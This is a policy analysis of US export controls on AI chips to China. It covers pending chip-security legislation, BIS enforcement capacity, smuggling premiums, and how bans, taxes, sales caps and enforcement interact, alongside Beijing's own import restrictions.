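Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and in July lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported China's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

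Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a measure to it greatly improves the measure's chances of becoming law. Negotiators from both chambers released their agreed text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The text includes all three chip bills, as AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports. The bill was not yet law on 9 December, when the House Rules Committee was due to consider it before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

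The March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the chip. It can be timing software or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Faisal, writing four days before the December text came out, described a similar choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. The act may therefore require much less technology than its supporters and opponents suggest.

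Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving an owner time to prepare. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the practical point is sound, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case support it. The Commerce Department could solve the problem by requiring random visits, which the quoted wording does not forbid.

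The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If the president signed the act in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028. The third measure, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). BIS already requires one, but it could withdraw its rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. A law would make withdrawal harder and strengthen the government's position in court if a cloud company argued that renting out computing time is not an export.

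### BIS's resources

BIS's enforcement budget of about $55 million a year covers all controlled goods, from chips to aircraft parts. It would pay for 275 employees if each cost $200,000 in pay, travel and equipment. The budget is about 0.013% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which reached an annual rate of about $430 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That revenue overstates Nvidia's exports because it includes sales inside the United States, but the budget also has to cover every other company. The servers allegedly diverted over a few weeks in 2025 in the Super Micro case were worth nine times the yearly budget.

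The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for all of BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. This can't be compared directly with the $55 million because the request would also fund writing rules and reviewing licences. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would not meet the agency's needs, and they describe its technology as outdated. Meanwhile, the November rule has added licence applications from five countries and from data centres that serve Chinese customers.

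Inspections are cheap compared with the hardware. If a visit by two people costs $20,000 and covers 2,000 GPUs worth $60 million, that is 0.03% of the GPUs' value. It is harder to find enough trained people and get permission to enter buildings in other countries. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS approve private auditors, a system that does not yet exist. This would add staff quickly, but if sellers could choose and pay their own auditors, strict auditors might lose business. BIS could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself and charging the sellers.

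### Objections from industry and transit countries

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing, and Foster has an interest in the bill. But the company's work on location software makes his account credible, and "untested" is a better objection than "infeasible". A trial on a few thousand chips would show how often the checks wrongly flag honest owners.

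Timing checks raise fewer privacy concerns than audits of cloud providers. They reveal roughly where a chip is, and a large data centre is already hard to hide. Auditors learn which companies rent computing power and how much, information that competitors would like to have. They could limit disclosure by reporting only customers near the 12 million TPP threshold, though they would still have to see the other accounts.

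The security objection is more serious. Any new function that responds to outside messages gives hackers something else to attack, and it would add to Beijing's fears of tracking and remote shutdown. A location check does not need the power to shut down a chip, and Nvidia could let independent experts inspect the code. That might reassure a bank in Singapore but is unlikely to reassure Beijing. A tracking requirement could therefore reduce legal sales to China even if the software is safe.

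The industry association also fears lost exports. Sputnik (2026), citing NBC, reported that three companies developing location technology (GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis) told congressional leaders that better checks would increase sales and speed up export approvals. The companies would profit from the bill, as their letter acknowledged. Their argument is still plausible for the five countries that now need licences, because BIS could approve a Malaysian buyer more readily if it could confirm every week that the chips were still in Malaysia. Buyers in countries that need no licence would only have extra work from the checks.

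Singapore has reacted cautiously to the November rule. In a joint statement reported in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and discussing with Washington "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using its name to evade other countries' export controls. Local cloud companies have reason to complain, because an American competitor in the same city can receive the same servers without a licence.

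Malaysia was already investigating smuggling before the rule. Techkoll reported in December that the country is building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology. The plan may be unrelated to the rule, but a country that needs BIS's approval for each shipment of Nvidia chips has good reason to keep a second supplier.

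## How a ban, a tax, a sales cap and enforcement trade off

The US government can limit the AI chips that reach China in four main ways. A ban stops legal sales, a tax makes the chips more expensive, a sales cap limits their number, and enforcement makes smuggling harder. Each measure changes how well the others work. For example, a ban sends customers to smugglers, while better enforcement lets the government charge a higher tax without losing buyers to the black market.

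### When buyers choose the taxed chip

If a chip is available both legally and from smugglers, buyers who care only about price will choose the legal one as long as the tax passed on to them is smaller than the smuggling premium. Tom's Hardware reported a 50% premium in January 2026, when a server with eight H200s cost about $330,000 from a smuggler and $220,000 at Nvidia's list price. With a 25% tax passed on in full, the legal server would cost $275,000, or $55,000 less than the smuggled one, and the two prices would be equal with a 50% tax.

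The list price may already have included the duty, which took effect that same month. If Nvidia had added the full 25%, the price before duty was $176,000, and the duty could rise to 87.5% before the legal server cost as much as the smuggled one. The legal server is cheaper whether or not the list price included the duty.

Sellers don't always pass on the whole tax. If Nvidia absorbed half of it, a 25% tax would raise the price to only $247,500. A one-third revenue share, instead of a tax, would be enough to raise the price by 50%.

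A legal server also comes with a warranty and carries less legal risk. Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. If the warranty and lower legal risk were worth $20,000 to a buyer, the tax could reach 59% before smuggling became more attractive. But a licensed buyer must also accept restrictions on who uses the chips, and a military laboratory cannot get a licence at any tax rate.

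The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, predicted that the 15% charge on H20 sales would increase smuggling. This is plausible compared with untaxed legal sales, because any tax makes the legal chip less attractive. But a tax below the premium on smuggled chips should reduce smuggling of that chip compared with a ban.

### How enforcement supports a tax

The January premium is a poor guide to how high a tax can go, because Chinese customs officers were blocking legal H200s at the time and buyers were short of them. If legal servers were easy to get, smugglers would have to cut their prices. In March 2025 smugglers were selling H200 servers for about $250,000, which is $25,000 less than a legal server would have cost with the full 25% tax, assuming the same list price.

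The tax therefore has to stay below the markup that smugglers need to cover their costs. Suppose a smuggler pays $220,000 for a server and needs another $20,000 for freight, middlemen and risk. The table shows the lowest price the smuggler can charge and the highest tax that keeps the legal server competitive, both calculated with the break-even formula for seizures.

| Share of servers lost to seizures | Smuggler's lowest price | Highest tax, if fully passed on |
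|---|---|---|
| 5% | $253,000 | 15% |
| 15% | $282,000 | 28% |
| 25% | $320,000 | 45% |
| 40% | $400,000 | 82% |

A 25% tax works once smugglers lose about one server in eight. Raising the share they lose from 5% to 25% would let the government collect another $67,000 in tax per server. On 10,000 servers, roughly the number that the chips in Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would fill, the extra revenue would be about $670 million, twelve times what BIS spends on enforcement in a year. This assumes that buyers would still want the servers at the higher price and that Beijing would let them in.

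Legal sales can help enforcement by taking customers away from smugglers, but they can also make smuggled chips harder to identify. Under a ban, any recent H200 in a Shenzhen data centre is suspicious. Once some are legal, an investigator has to match the chip's serial number to a licence.

### When legal sales add to smuggling

The price rule applies only to buyers who would accept the same chip from a legal seller or a smuggler. A developer who wants a B300, which has more than twice the H200's processing speed, won't be satisfied with a legal H20 or H200. Khan and colleagues therefore assumed in their projections that China would keep smuggling Blackwell chips if only the H200 were legal, but would not need to if the US allowed sales of a Blackwell chip.

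Legal sales could increase the amount of computing power that smugglers bring in. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* predicts that smugglers will switch to Blackwell and to Rubin, the generation after it. Suppose a smuggler who used to bring in one H200 server, with a capacity of 8 H100e, loses that customer to Nvidia and brings in a B300 server, with a capacity of about 18 H100e, for someone else. The smuggler now brings in 10 H100e more than before, and China's total rises from 8 H100e to about 26. Smugglers can only make this switch if they can find B300s, which became harder in 2026.

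For China's total not to rise, every H100e sold legally has to displace one H100e from another source. If smuggling is the only source affected,

change in China's total = legal sales − reduction in smuggling

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025. About half of the chips were Blackwells. The rest were older chips, totaling roughly 150,000 H100e, that legal H200s could easily replace. The table compares both amounts with several volumes of legal sales, counting each H200 as one H100e.

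| Legal H200s in a year | Share of 2025 smuggling they must displace | Increase in China's total if smuggling of older chips stops but Blackwell smuggling continues |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 17% | None |
| 500,000 | 104% | 350,000 H100e |
| 1 million | 208% | 850,000 H100e |
| 2 million | 417% | 1.85 million H100e |

Legal sales of 80,000 chips could leave the total unchanged if they replaced just over half of the smuggled older chips. Sales of 500,000 would raise the total even if all smuggling stopped. The estimate of smuggling in 2025 is very uncertain, but even at the top of its range, almost 1.3 million H100e, a million legal H200s would have to displace 78% of the smuggled supply to keep the total from rising.

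Some buyers might otherwise have rented chips abroad. Buying H200s instead would move their computing power to China without adding to it.

Not all the chips smuggled into China stay there. According to Stan, a Shenzhen vendor said he also sells to Russians and Iranians. If Chinese companies bought more chips legally, smugglers might have more to sell to those customers. Those sales would lower the total number of chips in China without serving Washington's wider aims.

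### Taxes compared with caps

A tax raises the price by a set amount and lets buyers choose how many chips to buy, while a cap sets the quantity and lets the market determine the price. Suppose Chinese companies would buy two million H200s at $30,000 each, and every $15,000 increase in price would cut their purchases by a million. The government could limit sales to one million with either a 50% tax or a cap. In both cases, the chip would be worth $45,000 to the last buyer who gets one.

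The extra $15,000 per chip is a *scarcity profit*, which exists because the government restricts supply. On a million chips it totals $15 billion, and who collects it depends on the policy.

| Policy | Who collects the $15 billion |
|---|---|
| 50% tax, fully passed on | US Treasury |
| Cap, with Nvidia charging $45,000 | Nvidia |
| Cap, with Nvidia charging $30,000 | Chinese companies that get the chips |
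| Cap and a 25% tax | Treasury gets $7.5 billion; Nvidia or its customers keep the rest |
| Cap, with the government auctioning the licences | US Treasury |

The fourth row resembles the H200 policy. When the cap limits sales, the tax takes part of the scarcity profit without reducing the number of chips sold. An auction would raise more money than the 25% tax, but Congress would probably have to change the law that bars fees for export licence applications. Under a ban, smugglers collect the scarcity profit on the chips they deliver, although some of it goes to freight, bribes and lost shipments.

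Taxes and caps also differ when the government misjudges demand. If Chinese companies wanted 50% more chips at every price, the 50% tax would let in 1.5 million chips. The cap would still hold sales at one million, and the price would rise to $50,000. A cap is therefore safer for a government that worries mainly about China's total computing power. But once exporters have used up the cap, the remaining buyers can't buy chips legally, just as under a ban, and smugglers can serve them.

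The existing cap is generous. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire cites estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, in which case the cap would allow a million to go to China. He calculates that these would increase the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250% over Chinese chips alone. CNAS (2026) puts the limit at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice the expected output of Chinese factories that year. McGuire adds that applying the same formula to Blackwell could allow sales of 2.5 million Nvidia GB300 chips to China in 2027.

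AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) proposes tying the cap to the ratio between the two countries' total computing power instead. It estimates that the United States has nine to twelve times as much as China and suggests letting the ratio fall to about eight or nine to one. Representative John Moolenaar would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one.

Suppose the United States has 18 million H100e and China has 1.8 million. An eight-to-one limit would let China have 2.25 million, or 450,000 more. A ten-to-one limit would allow no increase until the American total grew. Smuggled and domestic chips would count toward the limit, so more smuggling would leave less room for Nvidia's legal sales.

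This approach requires a good estimate of how much computing power China has. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips spans about 1.3 million H100e, nearly three times the allowance in the example. Huawei's output is also disputed. According to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. A ratio could still guide policy over several years, but it would be too imprecise for decisions on individual shipments.

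### Effects of the four policies

The table compares the policies when each is used mainly on its own. For the ban, the tax and the cap, it assumes that Beijing lets legal chips in.

| | Ban | Tax | Sales cap | More enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power reaching China | Lowest legal supply, partly offset by smuggling | Depends on demand | Rises until exporters reach the cap | Falls, unless buyers rent abroad |
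| Smugglers' profit | High | Low on the taxed chip, largely unchanged on better ones | Low until exporters reach the cap | Higher per server, but on fewer servers |
| US revenue | None | Up to $7,500 on a $30,000 chip at 25% | None without a tax or auction | None directly, but allows a higher tax |
| Nvidia's sales | Loses legal sales to China | Keeps most of them if the tax is low | Limited, possibly at higher prices | Loses sales to front companies |
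| Demand for Chinese chips | Higher | Slightly higher than with untaxed sales | Higher once exporters reach the cap | Higher |

Nvidia earns money on most smuggled chips, because someone usually bought them from Nvidia or a server maker at the normal price before sending them to China. Under stricter enforcement, the company therefore loses some sales, even if it never knowingly supplied a smuggler. The loss is small while other customers are waiting for chips, because Nvidia can sell to them instead.

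### Selling to keep China on American chips

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, had argued for years that American companies should compete in China. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him saying in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". The Trump administration has also argued that selling older chips preserves the American lead and keeps Chinese developers on American technology.

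The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It argues that the American ban gave Beijing the protected market it wanted for Chinese chipmakers, and that the H200 is so old that selling it would not give away America's main advantage. But a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the important question is whether Washington allows the sale of a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that, without restrictions, China would buy more than two million in a year.

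Nvidia's lost sales are a stronger argument against chip controls over the long run than they were in 2026. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) cite Federal Reserve research finding that the controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. They argue that companies with a smaller market invest less in research. But in late 2026, Nvidia could not make enough chips for its other customers, and licensed sales to China were about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that a shortage temporarily weakens the effect, but expect companies to consider future Chinese demand when planning new products and factories.

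Khan and colleagues warn that making H200s for China could also reduce the supply of Blackwells, because both need similar memory and factory capacity.

The high premiums on smuggled chips show that Chinese chips are not a close substitute for at least some buyers. This supports Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, who said in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* that people would not smuggle on such a scale unless the Chinese industry were desperate for advanced chips. Supporters of sales have sometimes argued instead that China already has good chips of its own.

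### A strict ban with more enforcement

McGuire would deny China all AI chips. So would Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and told Axios, "No American AI chips to China." Khan and colleagues estimate that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

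The first range describes a ban that works perfectly. Smuggling at its 2025 rate would bring in about 210,000 B300-equivalents a year, measured by 8-bit speed. The Hudson Institute cites a projection that Huawei will make 62,000 to 160,000 in 2026, so smugglers could more than double China's new supply under a ban. A ban can still keep out more than smugglers bring in, as the H20 ban apparently did in 2025.

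McGuire also argues that a ban is easier to enforce than sales with conditions. Exporters of licensed chips have to certify that Chinese customers will keep military users out, but the most likely buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. BIS would struggle to prove that an exporter knew its certificate was false. This is a good reason to distrust the conditions as a safeguard, although a ban has the same weakness when a buyer in a third country signs a false statement about where the chips are going.

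Enforcement can also move the trade instead of ending it. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that the November licence rule disrupted the usual route and that smugglers have begun looking for routes through Europe. The shift may still reduce total smuggling, since new routes take time to set up and cost more. But the US government would then need more inspectors, or more help from European governments, to keep disrupting the trade.

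### Economists and the price gap

Some economists prefer a tax because smugglers pay for evasion out of the gap between the Chinese price and the world price. The larger the gap, the more they can spend on front companies and the more losses they can survive. When chips are sold legally and taxed, some of that money goes to the Treasury instead.

The gap is largest for the chips Washington is least willing to sell. Suppose the United States allowed sales of B300 servers with a 200% tax. At a normal price of $550,000, each would cost $1.65 million, far below the $3 million dealers were asking in December 2026. The Treasury would collect $1.1 million per server, or about $60,000 per H100e, compared with at most $7,500 on an H200 sold for $30,000. Selling 1,000 servers would raise $1.1 billion and, if none replaced smuggled ones, add about 18,000 H100e to China's total.

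A tax that high might be the best way to use price against smuggling, because buyers could legally get the same chip they would get on the black market. But few buyers may be paying $3 million, and legal sales would push the black-market price down. Supporters of a ban would also object that the customers willing to pay most could be the ones Washington most wants to exclude. A government that sold Blackwells this way would need a small sales cap as well as a tax.

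Revenue is a weak reason for the taxes tried so far. According to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Will Benefit Little from Chip ‘Export Tax,’ Economic Advisory Firm Says*, Oxford Economics expected the 15% share to raise at most about $1.5 billion, which is trivial beside a federal deficit of over $2 trillion. The Tax Policy Center cited a Wall Street estimate of about $2 billion. Both estimates were far too high, mainly because hardly any H20s were sold.

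Bloomfield and Gordon, who teach law at Fordham and Vanderbilt, instead propose stricter controls together with tax credits for the American companies that lose sales. They argue that controls already work like a tax on these companies, whose lobbying then makes the government switch between strict and lax rules. China can build up stocks during the lax periods, while American companies cannot count on the Chinese market. The H20's history fits this description well.

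The credits could be expensive. Nvidia lost about $10.5 billion of H20 sales by late July 2025. At its overall gross margin of 75%, replacing the lost gross profit would have cost about $7.9 billion, more than 140 times BIS's annual enforcement budget. A credit limited to extra research would cost less, but it might not be enough to end the lobbying. Paying Nvidia for lost Chinese sales is also hard to justify in a year when it can use the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers.

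### Whether controls help Huawei

A fourth group expects any control to help China become independent. In *Chip Challenge Goodbye Export Controls*, Christopher Cytera, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls controls ineffective in the medium term and "counter-productive in the long run". The chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted by the law and economics research centre ICLE, thinks the restrictions will let China win in the long term unless AI has decisive effects sooner.

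Export controls increase demand for Huawei's chips, but Huawei already cannot meet demand, so more customers would not lead to many more chips this year. The Hudson Institute reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027. In the short term, a ban therefore mostly leaves Chinese developers with less computing power than they would have if sales were legal.

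The argument is stronger over a longer period. Scarcity lets Huawei charge more, which gives it money for research and new factories, and Chinese programmers who have to use its chips will improve its software. How quickly Huawei can turn that money into chips depends partly on whether it can get chipmaking machines. ICLE notes that some critics of chip controls would sell China chips but tighten controls on these machines, making it harder for China to produce its own chips.

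William Reinsch of CSIS expects China to develop its own chips with or without American ones. Beijing was already promoting domestic chips in September 2024, before the H20 ban, but this was nearly two years after the first controls, so it does not show what China would have done without controls. Khan and colleagues expect Beijing to use purchasing rules to guarantee customers for domestic chips whatever Washington does.

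The choice depends heavily on timing. If the next two or three years of AI development matter most, limiting China's computing power now is more important to Washington than keeping Huawei weak later, which favours a ban. If the competition lasts for decades, keeping Chinese developers on American technology could matter more, provided that Beijing lets them continue using it.

### Beijing's power to refuse the chips

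China's legal imports cannot exceed the smallest of three amounts: what its companies want at the taxed price, what Washington's cap allows, and what Beijing approves. In 2026 Beijing's approvals were probably the smallest, at roughly 80,000 H200s. Under the demand assumed earlier, buyers would want fewer than that only if the tax exceeded 96%.

Li reported in July, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026), that Washington had licensed a broader group of buyers but deliveries were still negligible. Beijing's restrictions also covered weaker chips. According to Khan and colleagues, Chinese regulators had already banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, both of which Nvidia had weakened for China.

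Chinese commentators disagree about how many foreign chips China should accept. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a "buy" camp that wants the most advanced GPUs available so that Chinese AI does not fall further behind. Others would rather wait for domestic chips. Approving small batches is a compromise between the two.

That compromise undermines the American strategy of keeping China dependent on US chips. Beijing can limit imports of Nvidia chips to times when Huawei cannot meet demand. Legal sales would then fill the gaps in China's domestic supply without taking much business from Huawei.

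Beijing's restrictions also help smugglers. Those restrictions probably caused part of the January premium on H200 servers, and a lower American tax would not have removed that part.

Beijing could also change its mind quickly. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, letting them into the mainland would add about a third to the computing capacity China had on its territory at the end of 2025. Those chips and the roughly 80,000 that Nvidia has apparently delivered would use up about two-thirds of the million that McGuire thinks the cap allows. Washington could then control only the rest.
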